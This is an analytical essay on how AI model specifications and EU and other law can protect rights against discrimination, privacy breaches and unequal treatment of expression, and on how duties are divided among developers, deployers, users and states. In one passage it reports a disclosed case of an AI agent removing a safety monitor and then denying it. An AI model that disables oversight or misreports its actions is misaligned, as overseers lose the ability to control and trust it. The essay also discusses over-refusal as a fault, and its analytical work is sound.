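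A specification's examples matter as much as its wording. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. An order to reject everyone over 40 would be one such example. A harder case is an employer who asks the model to "prefer recent graduates" for a junior job. A compliant response would rank applicants on the skills the job needs, count a recent qualification from a 50-year-old the same as one from a 22-year-old, and warn the employer that the preference may disadvantage older people. Marking down everyone who left college before 2015 would be non-compliant, and refusing to rank anyone would also fail.

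For the pass threshold, a tester could require the 95% confidence interval for the gap in a matched-pair audit to stay within one percentage point of zero. If 6% of pairs get different answers, roughly as with GPT-3.5-turbo, then 10,000 pairs give a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.06/10,000) ≈ 0.0048

or about half a point. A model with no gap would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a gap of exactly one point would pass about 2.5% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points would fail, and so would a gap of the same size in the other direction.

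A limit of one percentage point between groups' selection rates is too loose when a tool selects few people. Rates of 5% and 4% differ by one point, but their ratio is 0.80, the lowest that passes the four-fifths rule. For selection rates below 20%, the tester could instead set the limit at a twentieth of the rate.

The model should also resist all of 300 varied instructions to discriminate, which would put its true failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To catch overcaution, the tester could allow the model to reject at most 2% of lawful requirements. No law sets these numbers, so the developer should publish them with its reasons.

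### A clause on privacy and reputation

> The model does not reveal, infer or help anyone find private facts about an identifiable person, and it does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing without a source it can name. No deployer or user can change these rules. By default, the model passes on information from one setting only if the person concerned would expect it to. A deployer can change this default for a stated, lawful purpose.

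The clause protects everyone the model has information about, including people in a user's files and in the model's memory of past chats. It doesn't cover facts about someone's public role, a user's own data, or inferences made for the person's benefit, such as a diagnosis. It would still block some legitimate work, such as that of a journalist who may need to find out who runs an anonymous disinformation account. The developer would have to approve such uses case by case.

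Text that users supply needs a separate rule. OpenAI's 2025 specification let the model turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, because someone who already has the material gains little from a new format. That reasoning is convincing for a translation but less so for a thousand phone numbers, since a spreadsheet makes it much easier to contact everyone on the list, although other software could produce the same one. A sensible rule would allow the conversion unless the user states a purpose that the alumni clearly wouldn't expect.

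Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to tell her manager that she will be late, and her calendar shows that she is taking her sister to a cancer clinic. A compliant assistant writes an email saying that she has a family commitment. It neither mentions the sister's illness nor refuses to write the email because the calendar contains health data.

OpenAI's current Model Spec has a new section on such situations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the section as the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents.

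The test has to use tasks like the email, because models protect privacy better when asked about it directly. If a model makes no forbidden disclosure in 3,000 different tasks, its true rate is probably below 0.1%. But a service that handles a million such tasks a day could still make up to 1,000 disclosures daily, so its developer needs a larger test for the most dangerous disclosures, such as home addresses. The tester should repeat a sample of the tasks, since a model may leak different facts on different runs. The model should also include all necessary information in at least 95% of tasks, or it could pass by staying silent.

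### A clause on expression

> The model helps people find lawful information and express lawful opinions equally, whatever their viewpoint. A deployer may limit the subjects its product covers or give the product a viewpoint, if users can see that it has done so. When the model declines part of a request, it does the rest and tells the user what is missing, why, and how to have a person review the decision. Deployers cannot switch off this notice.

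Deployers can change everything in the clause except the notice, because the CJEU has not recognized direct effect for freedom of expression and deployers have rights too. For example, a political party can reasonably offer a chatbot that argues for its program, and a bank's chatbot doesn't have to discuss abortion. The clause has exceptions for incitement to hatred and for manipulation aimed at particular people. If a detailed reason would help someone cause harm, the model can give a general one.

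If a user in Australia asks for a flyer criticizing the King of Thailand, a compliant model would write it, perhaps with a note that distributing it in Thailand could lead to prosecution. Refusing because of Thai law would be non-compliant, since that law doesn't apply to the user. Claiming a general policy against criticizing leaders would be worse if the model writes such flyers about other leaders.

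The tester could send 1,000 independent matched pairs of political requests and require the confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates to stay within two percentage points of zero. If 3% of pairs get different results, the margin of error is about 1.1 points. The earlier example of 30 refusals against 5 would clearly fail. This limit is looser than the one for discrimination because political requests never match as exactly as two copies of a résumé. A developer could still pass this test by replacing refusals with weak answers, so reviewers from both political sides should also compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The answers should include a notice for at least 95% of the omissions the reviewers find.

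### What no clause can do

A specification governs what a model does after training, so it can't make the collection of the training data lawful. If Amnesty International is right that the violation happens when a developer scrapes people's data, even a model that never reveals personal data would have been trained on data obtained through a violation. A company also can't use a specification to compensate someone who lost a job, or to handle a person's request to see or erase the data it holds about them.

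A model specification can't fulfill every rights duty. The model can refer someone to a human reviewer, but the company has to employ one with the power to change the decision. The model can't detect indirect discrimination from a single conversation. Separate filters can block a request no matter how well the model follows the specification. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its specification that measures such as monitoring for unusual activity fall outside it, partly because the model often lacks the context to decide.

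### Whether specifications shape behavior

Both companies accept that their models fall short of the standards set for them. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. About a week before the update, the company had disclosed that an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic writes that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to report such differences in the safety documents it publishes with its models.

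Some failures start in the wording of the specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and sent them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Cases in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common among requests on which models disagreed strongly. The researchers traced some of these cases to contradictions in the specification, such as between assuming that users mean well and guarding against harm, and others to ambiguous wording. The three models they used as judges agreed only moderately on which responses complied.

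These requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction. The method would still suit the three clauses above. For example, a developer could generate requests in which privacy conflicts with expression, then rewrite the clause where models strongly disagree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), revising ambiguous rules made a panel of model judges significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chats, as did giving the judges principles of interpretation. But judges can agree on a wrong reading, so a lawyer still has to check it.

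A clear clause also has to influence the model in situations that its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, reports encouraging results. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

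Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training generalized well in some cases and poorly in others, depending on the training material. Neither source tested clauses about fundamental rights.

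Together, these findings suggest that a developer should train a model on the reasons for a clause and on varied cases, but never on the test used to check whether the model follows it. A developer that uses hiring cases to train a model on the discrimination clause could test it on lending and housing. If the model passes only in hiring, it has probably learned how to handle résumés without learning to avoid discrimination more generally.

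### AI that follows the law

Some legal scholars propose the more general rule that AI systems should obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within legal limits and should refuse to take illegal actions for them. They would start with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents. Earlier proposals involved translating a few legal rules into computer code, but current models can read laws as written.

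*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can borrow methods of legal interpretation as well as the content of laws, an idea close to the interpretive rule derived from indirect effect. Thais and colleagues see another advantage in that human rights law has force regardless of what any particular group prefers, whereas developers usually train models on people's preferences or on general ethical commitments.

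The idea already has some influence. OpenAI's root rules require its models to avoid breaking the law, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider. But a duty to follow the law covers less than a duty to respect rights. A chatbot that writes leaflets for only one political party breaks no law in most countries, so a law-following model could still violate the expression clause.

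The same request can be lawful in Australia and a crime in Thailand. A developer could set minimum standards based on widely ratified treaties, adapt the rest of the model's behavior to the law that applies to the user and the person affected, and tell users when a local law has limited an answer. In the 2025 version of its model specification, OpenAI promised this kind of transparency for its own products, especially where fundamental rights are at stake, but only encouraged its business customers to provide it.

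Some laws themselves violate human rights, and none of the above solves that problem. The UN Guiding Principles tell companies to comply with applicable law and, when it conflicts with international standards, to look for ways to honor the principles behind those standards. A developer might apply a censorship law only inside the country that passed it and disclose that it is doing so. It could instead not offer the product there, but then people in that country would lose access to everything else the model can do.

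**Private companies would interpret rights.** A developer that writes these clauses decides what equality or privacy requires for millions of people who never elected it. It may choose the readings that cost it least, or those that please a government it wants to sell to. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* starts by asking how and when the document will be amended, as one would ask of any constitution. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version of its model specification, but it doesn't have to act on the answers.

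Developers choose how to interpret rights duties whether or not they write those choices down. Publishing a clause with its legal source gives a court or regulator a specific interpretation to correct. This is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't make the developer's interpretation authoritative. A developer should therefore change a clause when a court rejects the interpretation behind it, and keep the old versions public so that people can see which rule applied to them.

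**Models misjudge legal questions.** The leading models that Thais and colleagues tested reasoned poorly about human rights, and their answers to repeated questions varied considerably. Earlier research they review consistently found models far more reliable at legal knowledge than at legal inference. Newer models may well do better, but a model that has to decide whether each request is lawful would still fulfill some unlawful requests and refuse some lawful ones, or many if it is cautious.

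This objection is strong against a clause that only tells a model to obey the law or respect human rights, but weaker against clauses that name specific conduct, because lawyers have then done most of the legal reasoning before the model receives a request. The model doesn't need to know the case law on age discrimination to ignore a graduation date. It still needs judgment for borderline cases, such as whether a criterion is a proxy for age. There it can rank the applicants without the doubtful criterion, say so, and leave the decision to someone at the company who can take legal advice before rejecting anyone.

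## Dividing the duties among developers, deployers, users and states

Even with a well-written specification, someone has to test the product, answer complaints and compensate the people a model harms. Each company involved can plausibly say that these duties belong to another. A workable rule is to give each duty to whoever can foresee, prevent or repair an infringement with the least harm to other people's rights.

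The rule adapts the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, but it mainly weighs harm to rights rather than financial cost. Blocking a mayor's name throughout ChatGPT was cheap for OpenAI, but it deprived voters of information. The rule favors a check that withholds only the false accusation, because this harms everyone else less, even though it is more expensive for the developer.

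One company can rarely do all three things, so the rule usually divides the duties among several parties, as Teichmann does in the hiring case.

Assigning duties to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm needs two corrections. For open-weight models, the developer's duty should depend on what it could have done before release. Victims also shouldn't have to work out which company was best placed to prevent the harm. The GDPR handles the second problem well. Under Article 82, if several companies are responsible for damage from the same use of personal data, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

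### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose a systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

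Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Risks to fundamental rights are one of their five types of risk, and their examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. But they name only four risks that every signatory must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
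- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For everything else, the signatory lists possible risks, analyzes their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The sources it should consider include "discriminatory bias" and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. A hiring model that obeys an instruction to reject older applicants would fit that description.

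For each systemic risk, a signatory has to evaluate the model, usually bring in independent evaluators as well, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that concludes that discrimination isn't a systemic risk can skip these steps for it. Harmful manipulation covers some harm to rights, such as exploiting people because of a protected trait, but it doesn't cover a biased shortlist, because that doesn't manipulate anyone.

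An earlier draft had required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. When the third draft made this optional in March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. They considered it undemocratic to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed on. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, also objected. The final version partly addressed these objections by requiring signatories to consider rights risks when they compile their list. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now still finds the guidance "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights", according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

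The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, treat a risk as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, including the link to the most advanced capabilities. They also took international approaches into account, as the Act required. Their text covers models, not finished AI systems, so on this reasoning a biased hiring tool falls mainly under the separate rules on high-risk systems.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) criticize the definition of systemic risk itself. They warn that it may exclude discrimination at scale and systematic false statements, although both could destabilize institutions and fundamental rights. In finance, where the concept comes from, regulators look at how failures spread between connected institutions, not just at each institution's own properties. A small model that many employers use could therefore be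 a systemic risk, even if a huge model that hardly anyone uses is not. Hacker et al. propose judging AI risks by the scale of the damage, whether it adds up to a collective harm, whether it is irreversible and how far it can spread through connected systems.

GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names and most newer models don't, while small open models still penalize dialects. Discrimination is clearly not specific to the most advanced models, so the drafters could reasonably leave it off the mandatory list. For the same reason, the definition of systemic risk is a poor guide to which rights a developer should protect. Privacy fits the definition more closely, because language models identify the people behind anonymous accounts far better than older methods did. A signatory would struggle to explain why this isn't a systemic risk.

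The assignment rule would require more of developers than the Code does. A developer can't foresee every use, but it can test once for bias based on names and dialects and share the results with thousands of integrators. If the developer doesn't run the test, each integrator has to do so without seeing the training data, or nobody does it. The test also places almost no burden on other people's rights.

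### The 15-day incident report

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If a model directly or indirectly led to an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the first report is due within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty applies even if a signatory only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

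The first report must describe the harm, the people affected and the chain of events. Later reports must add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

This duty extends beyond the four listed risks to discrimination and data protection breaches. But the 15 days start only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If an employer's tool rejects too many people from one group, the developer may never hear about it. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to monitor the media, research and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. The signatory doesn't have to notify the victim, though, so someone who could sue may not learn that a report exists.

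### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest online platforms and search engines a separate duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million.

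By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT creates for fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI needs a yearly independent audit and a compliance team separate from its operations. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

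Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act doesn't require systemic risks to be specific to advanced capabilities. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI can't leave out discrimination on the grounds that older models discriminated too. Partly for this reason, Hacker and colleagues think that law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. In an example from The Next Web, the Act should cover a user's request for the candidates in a local election but may not cover the discussion that follows about whom to vote for. The Commission had not published its full decision when the article appeared.

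Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI's risk assessment could also cover ChatGPT's conversations, because the company must assess its service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. Including it could determine whether the assessment is useful for someone like Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. An assessment limited to search would leave out the answers ChatGPT gives without looking anything up, which are more likely to contain invented facts.

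The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but that might have helped OpenAI avoid liability, because platforms usually aren't liable for content their users upload until they know it is illegal. The Next Web points out that applying this rule to a chatbot would treat the model's own words as someone else's content.

The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks. They could use this data to check whether ChatGPT answers voters equally well in different languages, a comparison that no single user can make. The designation doesn't cover other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and providers of rival chatbots have no such data-access duty until the Commission designates their services.

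### Integrators, fine-tuners and open weights

A company that builds a hiring product on a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. It has to manage risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. This fits the assignment rule because the company knows what the product is for, though it often can't see why the model behaves as it does.

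The European Union strengthened the duty to share this information in Regulation 2026/1744. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Companies that break this duty can now be fined.

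A company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants, becomes its provider. The original provider then has to cooperate and disclose known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for a small firm that never expected such a use, but harder to defend for a large company that includes this prohibition in its terms while knowing that many customers use its product for hiring.

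Fine-tuning creates another gap. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold doesn't measure how much the modification changes the model's behavior. Tripathy and Buckmann's biased version of Gemma 3 needed only a tiny fraction of that compute. Only the fine-tuner could have foreseen and prevented that bias, so a rule that assigns duties on that basis would require it to test the model again, however little compute it used.

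When a model's weights are open, the developer and deployer may never make a written agreement, because anyone can download the model without contacting the developer. The developer can still publish its test results and known failures with the weights. Whoever then runs the model controls the prompts, filters and corrections, and should be responsible for them.

### Deployers and impact assessments

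Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is affected, what could go wrong, who oversees the system and how people can complain, and then notify the market surveillance authority. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed it to December 2, 2027.

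Secondary sources give different dates for this regulation's adoption, probably because it took several steps. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council decided on June 29. The regulation is dated July 8, which EUR-Lex also records as the date of signature. The European Union published it on July 24.

The regulation also makes the assessment easier to complete. A deployer can refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire. Reusing the earlier assessment saves work, but companies that have so far looked only at data protection may copy it and add little about equality or freedom of expression.

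Most private employers don't have to do the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants is using a high-risk system but falls outside all three groups. It will have other duties, such as monitoring the system, assigning a competent person to oversee it and telling applicants that it uses AI. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. None of these rules requires the employer to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups.

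The high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027, unless the provider significantly changes its design after that date. Replacing the underlying model would arguably count as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without one.

The retailer should carry out an assessment like any public employer under the assignment rule, because it chooses the criteria, holds the records and can stop using the tool. An assessment would also leave applicants no worse off. The best argument for the exemption is that assessments would burden small firms, but a short questionnaire would address that better than exempting nearly every private employer.

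### When the vendor makes the decision

In the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent but rejected the claim that it was an employment agency. She contrasted the company's screening software with a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer may use in hiring without delegating any decision. She saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person, because employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by automating their decisions.

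This test is close to the assignment rule. A vendor whose product scores applicants can foresee and prevent bias in the scores, while a maker of spreadsheet software can't. A developer that supplies only the general-purpose model looks more like the spreadsheet maker, unless it also sells a hiring product or advises the employer on how to rank applicants.

The vendor may also be the only company that can see a pattern across employers. Workday told the court that its software had been involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. A vendor with millions of applications can detect a gap of a few percentage points between groups that an employer with 200 applications can't. The rule would therefore make the vendor responsible for finding such gaps and the employer for acting on them. The vendor would need data on which groups applicants belong to, which it often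 lacks, and the EU's strict conditions for using such data would make finding gaps harder.

Under EU data protection law, a vendor can also be responsible when its customer makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only in limited cases and with safeguards. If a recruiter almost always follows a tool's ranking, a rejected applicant could argue that the ranking was itself an automated decision.

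### Personal data and false statements

Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and has most of the duties. A processor uses the data on the controller's behalf. An employer is usually the controller for its applicants' data, and its software vendor is usually the processor. The developer is the controller when it collects training data or runs its own chatbot. If a vendor starts using the applicants' data to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that use.

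These roles suit the assignment rule fairly well because they depend on who actually has control rather than on the label in a contract. An integrator that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters has chosen that purpose, so it can't pass the responsibility to the developer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server is also responsible for what they do with it.

The division of duties is clearest when a developer's own chatbot makes a false statement. Only the developer can correct the model or block the claim, so it should do both. In September 2025 a Hamburg court treated such a statement as the company's own when it issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

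Customers who use a chatbot on a bank's or an airline's website are dealing with that company and can reasonably expect it to take responsibility for the chatbot's answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The case was about a consumer's money, not a fundamental right, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot's false accusation against someone.

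A victim can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the harm doesn't have to be serious, but the victim has to show that it happened. This is easier for someone who lost a job over a false accusation than for someone who only fears that strangers have read one.

### What the Product Liability Directive omits

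The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would solve many of the problems facing someone harmed by a model.

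The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognized harm to mental health. Legislators stated that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own to support a claim. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased ranking therefore has no claim under the directive.

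A false accusation that causes diagnosed depression might qualify. The developer could argue that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information or as part of how the software works.

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims that require fault. It would have helped victims of high-risk AI obtain evidence and prove causation, including in discrimination cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claimants now have to rely on national law and the separate rules on data protection and equality. They can also complain to an authority under the AI Act, but they can't claim damages under it.

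### What users owe

Users should be responsible for what they deliberately do with a model. Someone who has a chatbot write a false accusation and then posts it can be liable for defamation. A person who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the Act doesn't apply to them, but criminal and tort law still do.

Users are much less able to prevent a model's mistakes than harms they ask it to cause. Developers often tell users to check every answer, which takes the developer little effort. But a user who asks who someone is may have no way to check the answer, and the person described can't check an answer they never see. A warning can reduce the user's trust in the answer, but the duty to prevent the error should stay with the developer.

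It can be hard to say who has acted when a user's prompt and a model together produce an output. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a copyright case, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether a chatbot's provider itself reproduces a press article when a user's instruction leads the chatbot to display parts of it. Privacy and defamation cases raise the same problem. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what the user contributed. The provider should answer for a false accusation that its model makes in response to a neutral question, but a user who works around several safeguards to get one should bear most of the responsibility.

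### What states have to provide

Companies can divide duties among themselves only if the law makes those duties enforceable. States also have to protect rights where no company has a reason to, and in Europe their positive obligations under human rights law may require this.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the EU, the UK and the United States signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, makes the role of states more specific. Parties must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI leads to human rights violations, and must ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision. But the convention gives states more freedom over private companies than over public authorities. A state can apply the convention's rules to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", so a job applicant's protection can vary greatly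 from one party to another. The convention also doesn't itself give the applicant a right to sue a company.

EU law assigns some of the detection to public bodies. Under Regulation 2026/1744, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain an AI system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. The AI Office supervises most systems whose developer made both the model and the product, as well as AI built into very large search engines. National authorities supervise most other companies, including employers that use someone else's tool. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will.

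These powers are useful only if authorities have the staff and political support to use them. In the United States, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they lose the help of an agency that can demand a company's records.

Britain has no general AI statute, and its Human Rights Act binds public authorities but not ordinary companies. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's AI tool therefore has to rely on equality and data protection law. In 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into how well the law protects human rights as AI spreads.

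### Three cases and their gaps

In the **hiring** case, proving that a tool discriminates is often easier than proving who lost a job because of it. Take the earlier tool that selected 40% of one group and 36% of another, with 5,000 CVs in each. If the whole gap comes from discrimination, about 200 people in the second group should have been selected. But the tool rejected 3,200 people in that group, so the chance that any one of them lost out because of the gap is

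200/3,200 = 6.25%

which is far below the "more likely than not" that civil courts often require. If every claimant had to meet that standard alone, the company would pay nothing although it had wronged 200 people.

Discrimination law partly protects job applicants rejected by an AI tool. In the EU, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice held that even an applicant who would not have got the job can receive compensation for sex discrimination, although national law may cap it at three months' salary. Collective actions can also help, but the EU's directive on them protects consumers, not job applicants. Nobody has to check whether several employers' tools reject the same people, and the developer of the underlying model will rarely have to pay.

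When a chatbot makes a **false statement** about someone, whoever runs it is clearly responsible for preventing and correcting the statement. Detection is weaker, because the person described usually finds out by chance and no law clearly requires the developer to search for false accusations or tell the people concerned. The developer could test a sample of names for invented crimes without publishing anything about those people, so the rule would give it that duty. If the statement comes from an open-weight model on an anonymous user's computer, there may be nobody to sue.

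A refusal rarely leads to compensation, because the user has usually lost only time, and a court would first have to find that the developer had a duty to answer. Users can see open refusals, but only a paired test can show that a model treats political sides differently. The Digital Services Act should make OpenAI look for such unequal treatment in ChatGPT's search feature. For most other chatbots, detecting it depends on volunteers, researchers and the developers' own published tests. A user needs notice and human review more than money, and others on the same political side need the developer to correct the model.

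| | Hiring | False statement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prevents | Developer reduces learned bias; integrator tests the product; employer sets lawful criteria | Whoever runs the chatbot, with the developer's help | Developer for the model and its filters; deployer for its own instructions |
| Who detects | Employer and vendor from real outcomes; equality bodies | Usually the person described, by chance | Users for open refusals; auditors for unequal treatment |
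| Who compensates | Employer; possibly the vendor | The chatbot's operator, if the victim proves damage; a user who spreads the claim | Usually nobody |
| Where nobody does | Checking for people whom many employers wrongly reject | Telling the person described; correcting anonymous copies of open models | Routine checks of most chatbots for bias between viewpoints |
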